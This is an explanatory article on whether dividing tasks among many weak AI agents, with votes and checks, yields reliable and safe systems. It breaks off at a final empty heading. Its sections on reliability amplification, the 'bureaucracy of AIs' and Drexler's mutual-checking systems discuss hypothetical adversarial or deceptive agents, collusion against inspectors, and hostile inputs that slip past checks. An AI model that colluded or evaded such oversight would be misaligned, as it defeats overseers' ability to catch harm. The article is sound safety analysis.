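# Splitting tasks among many weak AI agents with checks: risk bounds and coordination costs

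## What is proposed and the terms needed to judge it

Splitting a task among many weak AI agents is a proposed way to build AI systems that are both capable and safe. A designer divides a long task into small subtasks and gives each to a separate agent, rather than giving the whole task to one powerful model. The designer then checks the results and combines the ones that pass. Each agent is usually a call to a language model, a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. An agent is weak if it can do a small subtask with a known error rate but cannot do the whole task reliably.

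The AI safety textbook section *Task Decomposition* uses summarising a book as its example. One agent summarises each paragraph, others merge the paragraph summaries into page summaries, and so on up to the whole book. According to the textbook, the parts of a well-divided task can themselves be divided, agents can do them without knowing the rest, and the results fit back together. The book example may not fully meet the last condition. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, notes that summaries built this way may miss the high-level plot. It leaves open whether small contributions from workers who do not know the big picture can together solve a hard problem, and points out that some work must be done in sequence.

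*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), from Cognizant AI Lab, describes a simpler version of the scheme. It divides a task of s steps into subtasks of m steps each. A template turns each subtask into a prompt, an agent answers, and a small program extracts the actions to take and the information the next agent needs. If m equals s, one agent does the whole task, and if m is 1, every step has its own agent. The test case was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. Each agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The plan was fixed in advance, so the agents only had to execute it. According to the paper, how widely the method applies will depend on whether there are important problems that nobody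 can divide this finely.

A check is a separate step that accepts or rejects an agent's output. Its catch rate q is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of correct outputs it rejects. A designer can also give the same subtask to several agents and take a vote, as Meyerson and colleagues did.

### How errors compound

Let p be the per-step success rate, the probability that one agent does one step correctly. If a task has s steps, all of which must be right, and errors at different steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability p^s. At a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. The probability of success falls below 50% at step 69, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse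 Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same relationship as an upper bound: with an error rate of ε per step, the probability of success over s independent steps is at most e^(−εs).

The formula also implies, more encouragingly, that a small increase in p can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level. For a 50% chance, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9%, a gain that would look negligible on most tests, increases that length from 69 steps to 693.

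Splitting a task into subtasks does not by itself change its chance of success. A subtask of m steps succeeds with probability p^m, and there are s/m subtasks, so the whole task still succeeds with probability p^s, whatever the size of m. Splitting helps by creating points where errors can be caught and corrected. If each step is 99% reliable and a perfect check can judge only the finished task, a 1,000-step task needs about 23,000 complete attempts on average before one succeeds. If the same check can judge each step, and agents redo only the steps that fail, the task needs about 1,010 step attempts on average. Real checks are imperfect, but they can still help considerably. A check that catches nine in ten wrong steps, with no false alarms, cuts the error rate among accepted steps to about 0.1% and raises the chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly from 0.004% to roughly 36%.

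All of this assumes that steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, proves bounds that hold without it. If a task succeeds only when every step does, its success rate is at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' error rates and at most the success rate of the worst step. A task with fifty steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds between 50% and 99% of the time, compared with about 60% under independence. At 100 steps, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is still 99%, so the bounds rule out almost nothing.

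There is also direct evidence that p does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then fed them one word per turn and asked for the running sum. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the conversation history, and the more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not show the effect. The scheme avoids part of this problem, because an agent that starts with a fresh context has no record of old mistakes. It still inherits any mistake in the state that the previous agent passed on.

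Evidence from ordinary task performance is harder to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of increasing length and argues that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones, where the product formula gives 33%. But the ten-model average fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same rough calculation gives about 34%. The average therefore fell more slowly than the formula predicts, and Qwen3 30B looks like the exception.

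Researchers also disagree about how an agent's failure rate changes as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that existing data on research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In February 2026, Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure falls as the task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that curves of success against task length cannot show how the failure rate changes within a task. A pooled curve that seems to show a declining rate can also arise when tasks differ in difficulty and each has its own constant rate, or when the rate rises within each task. Zhao proposes running each task several times instead. The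 first results lean towards a rising rate for some models, but they depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors compound over a limited number of key decisions. This is a fair objection to pessimists who sometimes apply the product formula to tokens, which would predict failure for any long text. It has less force against applying the formula to steps when each step is a decision that the rest of the task depends on, as each move in the Towers of Hanoi is.

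Whichever account of the failure rate is right, recovery from errors matters a great deal, as Wang and colleagues show with a toy calculation. Suppose a run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance at each step of causing final failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps with no correction, and about 60% survive if each step has a 25% chance of correcting the error. The percentages are invented, but they indicate why designers emphasize checks so much.

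### Independence, edge and shared errors

Two agents are *independent* if learning that one got an item wrong does not change the probability that the other did. Two independent agents with 1% error rates are both wrong on one item in 10,000.

An agent's *edge*, written γ, is its accuracy on a yes-or-no question minus one half. An agent that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.1, and one that guesses at random has an edge of zero. Aksu shows that a majority of many independent voters is almost surely right if each has a positive edge and almost surely wrong if each has a negative one.

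*Shared-error correlation*, written ρ, is how strongly two agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) computes it by scoring each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong and correlating the scores. Two agents that are each right 80% of the time are both wrong on 4% of questions if ρ is 0, on 12% if ρ is 0.5, and on 20% if ρ is 1, in which case the second agent adds nothing. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports correlations from about 0.24 to as high as 0.85 between openly released models of different families. Its scale is somewhat different because it treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of a hidden continuous score.

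Correlation between agents is easy to confuse with correlation between the steps of one run, but the two can have opposite effects. If errors average 1% per step but are concentrated in a few bad runs, more runs finish without errors than p^s predicts. If the agents voting on a step tend to err together, or a check tends to fail when the agent it checks does, the extra agents prevent far fewer errors than their number suggests.

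### Statistical and catastrophic risk

*Statistical risk* is the expected loss of a rule over a stated distribution of cases. An example is the share of incoming invoices that a system files wrongly. Learning theorists prove bounds on statistical risk. *Catastrophic risk* is the probability that a system does severe harm, possibly on rare cases or on cases chosen by someone to cause that harm.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, and scores a learning system on two separate numbers, its probability of catastrophe and its performance when none occurs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes low-stakes settings, where average performance is the goal, from high-stakes settings, where the worst failures matter most. Aksu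 makes the same distinction mathematically, with one measure of reliability that averages over a distribution of problems and another that takes the lowest value over all possible problems.

A bound on statistical risk may not give a useful bound on catastrophic risk. For example, a system that handles a million requests with an error rate of at most 1% can make up to 10,000 errors. If ten of the million requests offer an opening for severe harm, the system can fail on all ten and still meet the bound. The bound does limit catastrophes, because each one is also an error, but a limit of 1% of requests is too loose to be useful. Even that limit no longer holds once an attacker chooses the requests, because they don't come from the distribution for which the bound was proved.

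*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes measuring the risk of catastrophe directly, as the probability that a model's output on a given distribution of inputs triggers a catastrophe detector. This is difficult because catastrophes are rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a catastrophe, and a detector that would have caught one. Christiano suggests searching for situations in which the system would behave catastrophically and training it on them before it acts. An exhaustive search takes exponential time, and he left a practical version as an open problem.

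### The case for the scheme and the evidence that bears on it

People give two reasons for dividing work in this way. The first is that the system can be more reliable than any single model. Meyerson and colleagues use "multi-agent advantage" to mean solving a problem that one agent alone cannot, and cite their error-free run of more than a million steps as an example. The second is safety, since no single strong model has to be trusted. Meyerson and colleagues argue that an agent that sees only one small step has little opportunity to do harm and is easier to confine and audit. Small models may also lack the dangerous behaviours of large ones. A related hope, known as amplification, is to build strong abilities out of weak systems that people already have reason to trust.

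Reliability mostly concerns statistical risk and safety mostly concerns catastrophic risk, so success at one does not imply success at the other. The Towers of Hanoi run is good evidence about error rates, but it did not test whether confined agents could do harm together. The safety case in the same paper is an argument without experimental support.

Arguments of that kind can identify a mechanism and the assumptions it needs, but they cannot supply a rate. A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real agents satisfy them. The law p^s is mathematically correct but may still be far off for a particular system. Measurements supply the values of p and ρ that the proofs require, but only for the models and questions tested. A correlation measured on exam questions may not hold for computer code.

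Sinha and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they could attribute the later drop in accuracy to those errors. By contrast, Wang and colleagues cite observational figures for SWE-agent, a system that edits computer code. Its edits eventually succeed 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A failed edit may make later ones more likely to fail, or failed edits may simply be more common on harder tasks. Because nobody assigned the errors at random, these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

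Field observation can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to test, but it rarely isolates their causes or gives reliable failure rates. Records of past runs have the same limits. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The sample includes no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

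## Arguments that many weak agents could be safer than one strong agent

Paul Christiano developed the idea of amplification in a series of posts in 2016, before the language models that now make it practical existed. The idea is appealing because people can examine a weak system more thoroughly than a strong one.

### Amplification and its price

His programme alternates two operations. In amplification, an agent splits a hard question among many copies of itself, one part each, and assembles their answers. The team is slower than a single copy but more capable. In distillation, training produces a new, fast agent that imitates the team. The new agent replaces the original and the cycle starts again. Distillation keeps the number of calls down. If each round uses ten calls, six rounds without distillation need a million calls to answer one question.

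Christiano compares this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A search through possible continuations finds better moves than AlphaGo's neural network does alone. The network learns to predict the result of the search, and the next search uses the improved network. In a critique that the research institute MIRI published with Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that Go has a final score, which shows whether the program is getting better. He says amplification has no such outside measure, so it can only go as far as the original agent's judgement would with unlimited time. Christiano agrees, but thinks that even people who work in short stints would eventually reach good enough answers.

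Amplification also makes failures more common. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad call spoils the team's answer. A team of ten calls then fails about 10% of the time. If an agent distilled from that team fails at the same rate, a team of ten such agents fails about 63% of the time. An agent that starts with a failure rate of one in a million also reaches about 63% after six rounds.

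### Reliability amplification

To fix this, Christiano proposes running a second procedure, reliability amplification, between the rounds. It starts with a policy (a rule for what an agent does in each situation) that is ε-close to benign, and is meant to produce one that is δ-close, with δ much smaller than ε. Formally, ε is a distance between probability distributions. Christiano simplifies this to a lottery in which the designer draws an aligned agent with probability 1−ε and an adversarial one with probability ε.

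Engineers have long used a simple version of this idea to make computers more reliable. Three machines calculate the same result, and the system uses the majority answer. If each machine fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability 3ε²(1−ε) + ε³. When ε is 1%, that is about 0.03%, so using three machines instead of one cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

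Agents that choose actions need a more elaborate procedure, in which three agents talk and each proposes an action. Each then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three agents are aligned, the outcome is good. If two are adversarial, it is probably bad, but this happens only about 0.03% of the time. Almost all the remaining risk comes from groups with exactly one adversary, which occur about 3% of the time. If the system picked a proposal at random from such a group, it would choose the adversary's a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be back at 1%. The gain therefore depends on how much better than chance two aligned agents are at recognising each other or a good proposal.

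This is easy with arithmetic, because all correct answers are identical, but harder with plans and designs, which can have many different good answers. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where the agent picks at random from the hundred. If agents with different good answers have no way to agree, the bad answer can't be distinguished from the rest, and adding more copies can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

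Long tasks add another difficulty because three aligned agents may each suggest a first move that makes sense only as part of a plan the other two do not have. Once the group adopts one of these moves, it depends on the agent that proposed the move, and the others cannot take over if that agent fails later. Christiano answers that the agents must work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. They also have to spend some of their limited time arguing, which leaves less for the task.

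The agents' abilities must also be roughly balanced. Two aligned agents can usually outvote an adversary that is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer one could steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw that neither can see. A group of three is about three times as likely to include an adversary as a single draw, so with such an adversary the procedure could do more harm than good. Using copies of one weak model is a natural way to get equal abilities, but copies tend to make the same mistakes, and the 0.03% figure depends on independence.

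Splitting a task among agents and voting on the results can produce more or fewer failures than a single agent, depending on how reliable each agent is and where the votes take place. A team of ten calls that each fail 1% of the time fails about 10% of the time. If three such teams vote on their finished answers, the failure rate falls to 2.6%, which is still worse than the single agent's 1%. If each call fails only 0.1% of the time, the same procedure lowers the failure rate to about 0.03%. The break-even point is a failure rate of roughly 0.3% per call. With the 1% agents, voting on each of the ten parts instead brings the team's failure rate to about 0.3%.

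These calculations assume that aligned agents always recognise each other. Christiano expected less in practice, perhaps a reduction in failures by a constant factor R that also lowers capability by Δ. If a round of capability amplification multiplies failures by R′ and adds Δ′ to capability, combining the two kinds of round can raise capability without increasing failures when Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R. For example, if a capability round makes failures ten times as common and a reliability round makes them about 3.2 times rarer, it takes two reliability rounds to offset the added failures. The capability round must therefore add more capability than the two reliability rounds remove. Christiano called this condition plausible but far from certain.

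### Inputs on which the agent usually fails

An early commenter on the proposal noticed that it assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing on any question, a majority vote of three cuts the error rate to 0.03%. But if the agent always fails on the same 1% of questions, voting leaves the error rate at 1%. If an agent fails 60% of the time on some input, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time, and larger votes fail even more often.

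Christiano answered that this is a separate problem, which he called security amplification. His definition of a benign policy already requires good behaviour on every input, so reliability amplification only deals with random failures. Security amplification is meant to make inputs that cause bad behaviour harder to find. This is closely related to catastrophic risk as defined above, because an attacker will search for such inputs. Christiano argues that if the search takes exponential effort, nobody will find one in practice.

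He proposed to do this with a technique called meta-execution, in which no agent ever sees the whole input. One agent might see a single word, another might learn only that a sentence has a certain grammatical form, and the system would build the meaning from many such partial views. If an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase, an attacker can no longer just send that phrase, but has to create a situation in which the agents are likely to produce it themselves. The agents can make this harder by choosing their words partly at random.

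Persuasive but false arguments are a more serious test, because some agent eventually has to judge them. Christiano hoped that judging them in small abstract steps would expose the trick. He admitted that an argument might remain convincing at every level of analysis, though he struggled to think of a plausible example that was also plainly wrong.

Christiano later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, although he still thought the basic approach plausible. A critic had explained that meta-execution is general enough to run any computer program, so a hostile input could in effect be a program that the agents carry out step by step. Every agent could behave well while the system did what the attacker wanted. Christiano had also expected that, even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure. The safety case therefore includes a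 clear account of how to reduce random failures, but protection against the inputs that matter most to catastrophic risk is still only a hope.

### Systems that check one another

Christiano's programme starts with an agent that is nearly always aligned. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, proposes arranging several AI systems that nobody fully trusts so that each has reason to expose the others. Some systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose which plan to use. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

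Drexler answers the usual objection, that the systems would collude, by arguing that collusion depends on conditions that a designer controls. It is harder among many different systems with opposed goals, few channels of communication and no memory of earlier rounds, especially if a single defector can expose the plot. It is easier if the systems meet repeatedly and can see what the others did, if everyone knows that the conditions favour collusion, and if it can succeed without everyone taking part. Drexler adds that designers have practical reasons to build systems this way, because diverse critics catch more errors and fixed models that treat each problem afresh give more stable results.

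Making many calls to one language model meets only some of these conditions. It provides many participants, and the designer can give each a fresh context and decide which messages it receives. But the participants are as similar as possible. If five critics each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a bad plan, the plan gets past all of them about 3% of the time, but if they are copies that always react the same way, it gets past them half the time. Drexler's argument therefore supports mixing different models more than adding copies of one. It relies on elementary game theory and includes no experiments showing how much diversity is enough.

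The blog post *Bureaucracy of AIs* describes a similar organisation. Managers divide a problem, problem solvers work on the parts, collators combine the solutions and inspectors check everyone's work. Police agents look for encrypted or hidden messages, and human overseers read a small sample of all messages. The agents are about as capable as a moderately intelligent person, so they are much stronger than the agents in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. They must also be "weakly aligned" before they join. Among other things, they must answer truthfully, accept being switched off and be unable to modify themselves.

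The post's main safety argument starts with a model that its makers are 99% confident will not turn on them. Giving hundreds of tasks to a single powerful system with a 1% chance of betrayal would make disaster nearly certain. In a bureaucracy, one traitor does less damage because the others will discover and report it.

This argument works if each agent has a separate 1% risk of being a traitor. Among a hundred agents, at least one traitor would then be likely, but a majority of traitors would be almost impossible. The argument fails if the 1% is the makers' doubt about the model itself, because the copies are then either all deceptive or all honest. Using a thousand copies would leave the risk at 1%, and if the model were deceptive, the inspectors would be too. Tests of a single model before deployment mostly leave this shared kind of doubt, so the post's argument is weaker than it looks.

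JustisMills, who helped edit the post, objected that meeting the entry requirements may be harder than building the bureaucracy itself. He also argued that agents rewarded for good performance would have a reason to gain influence over the agents that check them. The post concedes the first objection. It answers the second by saying that each agent has a fixed role and stops existing when the task is done, so it has no promotion to seek. But an agent could still have a reason to influence its inspector during the task. The post also concedes that the method suits problems whose solutions people can verify, such as a reactor design, and that solving AI alignment is probably not one of them.

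### A theorem about misaligned advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that imperfect systems can keep each other honest. In its model, a user called Alice must choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. Several AI providers have information that would help her, but each has its own preferences about what she does. Every provider fixes in advance the rules for how its model will converse. Alice sees these rules, talks to the models and then does what is best for her.

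The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences comes close to Alice's own. Let u(a, y) be the value to Alice of action a when the true state of the world is y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Here ε measures misalignment, and has nothing to do with the failure rate in Christiano's lottery. No single provider has to be close to Alice. The paper gives the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each of which wants patients to recover but favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. One company's sale is another's loss, so the biases cancel out in the average.

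Under this assumption, Alice's expected utility is at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly aligned model. The bound holds in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing only its own rule. The proof considers what would happen if one provider switched to the rule that is best for Alice. No provider gains from such a switch, so the weighted average of their utilities does not rise. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of Alice's utility both before and after the switch, so the switch can raise her utility by at most 2ε.

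The proof also requires that the outcome of the switch be the same whichever provider makes it. This holds if a perfectly aligned model could tell Alice exactly which action is best. The paper has another version without this requirement, in which Alice evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one.

To test the central assumption, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt, and took its judgments to represent a human's values. They then reworded the prompt up to 100 times to represent imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted mixture of these versions matched the original much more closely than any single version. A second test, which used people's film ratings as the target, gave a similar result. But rewordings of one prompt are a favourable case because their errors scatter around the intended target. A weighted average cannot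 remove a bias that every model shares equally, such as one towards the more expensive treatment.

The theorem bounds expected utility, so it concerns statistical risk. With ε at 0.01, Alice could lose 0.02 on every decision, or lose everything on one decision in fifty. The theorem also provides little assurance against collusion, since a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider changing course alone. The advisers in the model are well-informed systems that each address the whole question. The theorem therefore supports consulting several different models, or having them check each other, but it does not show that dividing a task makes it safer.

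### Aligned parts and the whole they form

Yudkowsky's main objection in the MIRI exchange is that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Searle used it to argue that following rules is not understanding. Yudkowsky grants that the room as a whole might understand Chinese, but observes that the person inside still couldn't use that understanding to order the meal they wanted. In the same way, good people who each carry out one step of a huge computation cannot steer it towards good ends if none of them knows what it is doing.

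Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical method for training neural networks. He considers a chain of agents that each exist for one day and can learn algebra in that time, but not calculus. He does not see how they could invent the method, unless they were blindly running a larger program that understood it. In that case, their good intentions would not affect what the program did with the method.

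One objection to the safety argument of Meyerson and colleagues is that confining an agent to one small step also gives it little opportunity to notice harm. Harmless subtasks can add up to a harmful whole, and an agent that sees only one of them has no reason to refuse.

Christiano replies that he never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores well regardless of what people want. He would begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He accepts that aligned agents could still together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification fails if it can gain capability only through such a search. The two agree about the logic but disagree about whether agents can do difficult intellectual work in small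 pieces without setting off a harmful search, which Christiano suggests settling by experiment.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker when people understand the plan, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, where the designers wrote it and could see what the whole system was for. It applies much more strongly when the agents decide how to divide the work and nobody reads the result as a whole.

He also points out that it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. A check's catch rate can therefore be high for wrong answers but very low for correct answers that contain something harmful. Christiano agrees that this is hard and proposes a smarter overseer with insight into how the weaker agent reached its answer. People would need to be able to trust that overseer.

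Yudkowsky also doubts that training can imitate a team of people faithfully enough to preserve their good intentions, and thinks an AI able to do so would itself be dangerously powerful. Christiano does not rely on perfect imitation. He wants the copies' flaws to make them less competent but not hostile. A system that uses fixed weak agents and never distils them avoids this problem, but gives up the step that was supposed to limit the computation required. Both men care about that limit. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail, and a simple vote among three agents already triples the computation.

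### Problems that resist division

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that people can divide hard problems well enough. He accepts that some divisions work very well, such as production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products. But a safety strategy based on division has to split every subproblem, then every part of that subproblem, and a single part that nobody can divide is enough to stop it.

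Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Some calculations have to proceed in order, and running parts of them in parallel saves little time without an exponential increase in resources. Agents could work one after another instead, but each would have to fit everything the next one needs into a short message, which is impossible for some calculations. A designer can get around this by giving each agent a trivial step, like the work of a single logic gate in a computer. Yudkowsky's objection then applies again, because no agent knows what the whole computation is for.

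Together, the two objections leave the designer with a trade-off over subtask size. Large subtasks let an agent understand what it is doing, but they are harder and put more context into each message. Small subtasks are easier to do and check, but the understanding has to come from elsewhere, usually from the person who wrote the plan.

Others think Wentworth overstates the case. One commenter on his argument pointed out that companies regularly achieve things no individual could, often by giving people different parts of the same project. Each extra employee may add less than the last, but still far more than nothing. This is good evidence that dividing work can help, but employees talk to each other, learn for years and usually know the company's goals. An agent that sees one prompt and is then shut down has none of these advantages.

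Ought, a research non-profit, ran the early experiments on this idea with human participants in the late 2010s. In one design, programmers took turns on a puzzle, each working for about ten minutes before handing over to someone who had only the code and notes left behind. Wentworth considers the attempt a complete failure and says people should have expected this from everyday experience with such arrangements.

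That is a critic's judgment of an early test, and the test's design limits what anyone can conclude from it. A person who has ten minutes may spend half of them working out what the previous person meant, while a language model can take in several pages of notes in seconds. The relay also tested a chain of handovers, the arrangement most prone to losing context, rather than a plan someone had carefully divided in advance. It is reasonable evidence that improvised division of work among strangers goes badly, but much weaker evidence about a task like the Towers of Hanoi, where a short message can hold everything the next agent needs.

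## Proofs about voting on small steps, and the million-step test

When a short message can hold everything the next agent needs, several agents can attempt the same step from the same starting point and vote on the answer. Mathematicians have studied such votes since the eighteenth century. Meyerson and colleagues used voting in MAKER, the system that completed their million-step run, which splits a task into single steps and has agents vote on each one. They also derived formulas for MAKER's reliability and cost.

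### Condorcet's theorem and Hoeffding's bound

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries that choose between two options by majority vote. He assumed that the jurors' verdicts are independent and that every juror is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern form of his conclusion, which is that the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of jurors (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 64.8% of the time, a jury of eleven about 75%, and a jury of 101 about 98%. The probability approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large jury settles close to p, which is more than half.

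The theorem gives no rate, but Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about sums of independent random quantities, does. With n voters who each have edge γ, the expected share of correct votes is ½ + γ. If ties count as errors, the majority fails only when the actual share falls short of this by at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a shortfall:

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2γ²n)

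In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2018) derive a version for votes with different weights, which reduces to this one when the weights are equal.

Solving for n shows that ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) voters are enough to push the error below δ. With an edge of 0.1, 231 voters guarantee an error rate below 1%, and 691 guarantee one below one in a million. This much lower error rate therefore takes only about three times as many voters, whereas reducing the edge to 0.01 means a hundred times as many are needed for the same guarantee.

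The bound never understates the error rate, but it can be very loose. For three voters who are each right 99% of the time, it allows an error rate of 24%, but the true rate is 0.03%. Berend and Kontorovich call it far too crude for committees with very competent members. They prove that the best weighted vote errs with probability at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (pᵢ − ½)·ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) over the voters. For the same three voters this gives 3.4%, still about a hundred times the true rate.

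Hoeffding's bound extends to long tasks. If n agents vote on each of s steps, the probability that any vote goes wrong is at most s·exp(−2γ²n), even if errors at different steps are related. The number of voters needed per step therefore grows only with ln s. For a million steps and agents that are right 99% of the time, 39 voters per step guarantee a 99% chance of success. MAKER's voting rule reaches the same chance of success with about a tenth as many voters.

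All these results depend on Condorcet's two assumptions. Repeated calls to one model with the same prompt are independent draws once the prompt is fixed, so independence is easy to get on a single step. The other assumption is harder to meet, because p has to exceed one half on every step, not just on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people, who may be right in most cases but usually wrong in certain kinds, such as those with witnesses who lie convincingly. The early commenter on Christiano's proposal noticed that voting cannot help with inputs on which an agent always fails. Aksu proves that when voters share a cause of error, even an unlimited number of them will err as often as that cause pushes their accuracy below one half.

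### Voting until one answer leads by k

MAKER has agents keep answering the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other, so the number of votes varies by step. Easy steps finish after k votes, and only disputed ones use more.

To find how often the right answer wins, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same rival. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, and its probability is p^(j+k)·(1−p)^j. Now reverse every vote. The rival wins, and the probability of the new sequence is p^j·(1−p)^(j+k). Whatever j is, the first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and its probability of winning is

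1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

This is also the solution to the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one of them has lost a fixed amount. Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds that the correct answer wins by p/(1−p), which is 99 when p is 0.99 but only 1.5 when p is 0.6.

If votes at different steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s) ≈ exp(−s·((1−p)/p)^k)

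For a target success rate t, the required lead is therefore about

k ≈ ln(s/ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1−p)), rounded up

so k grows with ln s. The expected cost follows from the speed at which the lead grows. The right answer gains 2p − 1 votes on its rival per call on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p−1) calls. The whole task takes about s·k/(2p−1) calls, a number of order s·ln s. Agents can cast the votes on one step at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

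With p = 0.99 and a million steps, the formulas give these values:

| Required lead k | Chance that one vote picks the wrong answer | Expected wrong steps in a million | Chance that every step is right | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 102 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

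Raising the lead from 3 to 4 adds a third to the cost and makes success nearly certain where failure was probable. Less accurate agents need larger leads and many more calls. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, agents that are right 90% of the time need a lead of 8 and about 10 calls per step. At 60% accuracy they need a lead of 40 and about 200 calls per step, and at 51% a lead of 402 and about 20,000 calls. In theory any accuracy above 50% is enough, but agents only slightly above it would cost too much to use.

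### What subtask size does to the cost

Suppose each agent does m steps in one call, and the vote compares whole answers. An answer is entirely right with probability p^m. One particular answer with a single mistake has probability (1−p)·p^(m−1). The ratio between the two is still p/(1−p), so a lead of k is as informative as before. The trouble is that long answers rarely match each other. Only a fraction p^(m−1) of the samples give either the right answer or this rival, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. If c is the price of generating one step, the whole task costs about

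c·s·k / (p^(m−1)·(2p−1))

The cost therefore grows exponentially with m. With p = 0.99, the factor 1/p^(m−1) is about 1.1 for subtasks of 10 steps, 2.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If one agent does all million steps in a single call, the factor has more than 4,000 digits. The formula understates the cost of large subtasks because it counts only one rival answer, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, while a longer answer has more places where a single mistake can occur.

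This is a strong argument against very large subtasks, but it does not show that the smallest ones are cheapest. The factor hardly matters until m approaches 1/(1−p), which is 100 steps here. The formula also assumes that the price of a call is proportional to the number of steps, but every call also includes the cost of reading the instructions. If reading the prompt costs as much as doing one step, subtasks of ten steps are about 40% cheaper than subtasks of one. Finally, the exponential growth comes from comparing whole answers, so a system that asked for ten moves but voted on each move separately could avoid much of it.

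### The million-step run

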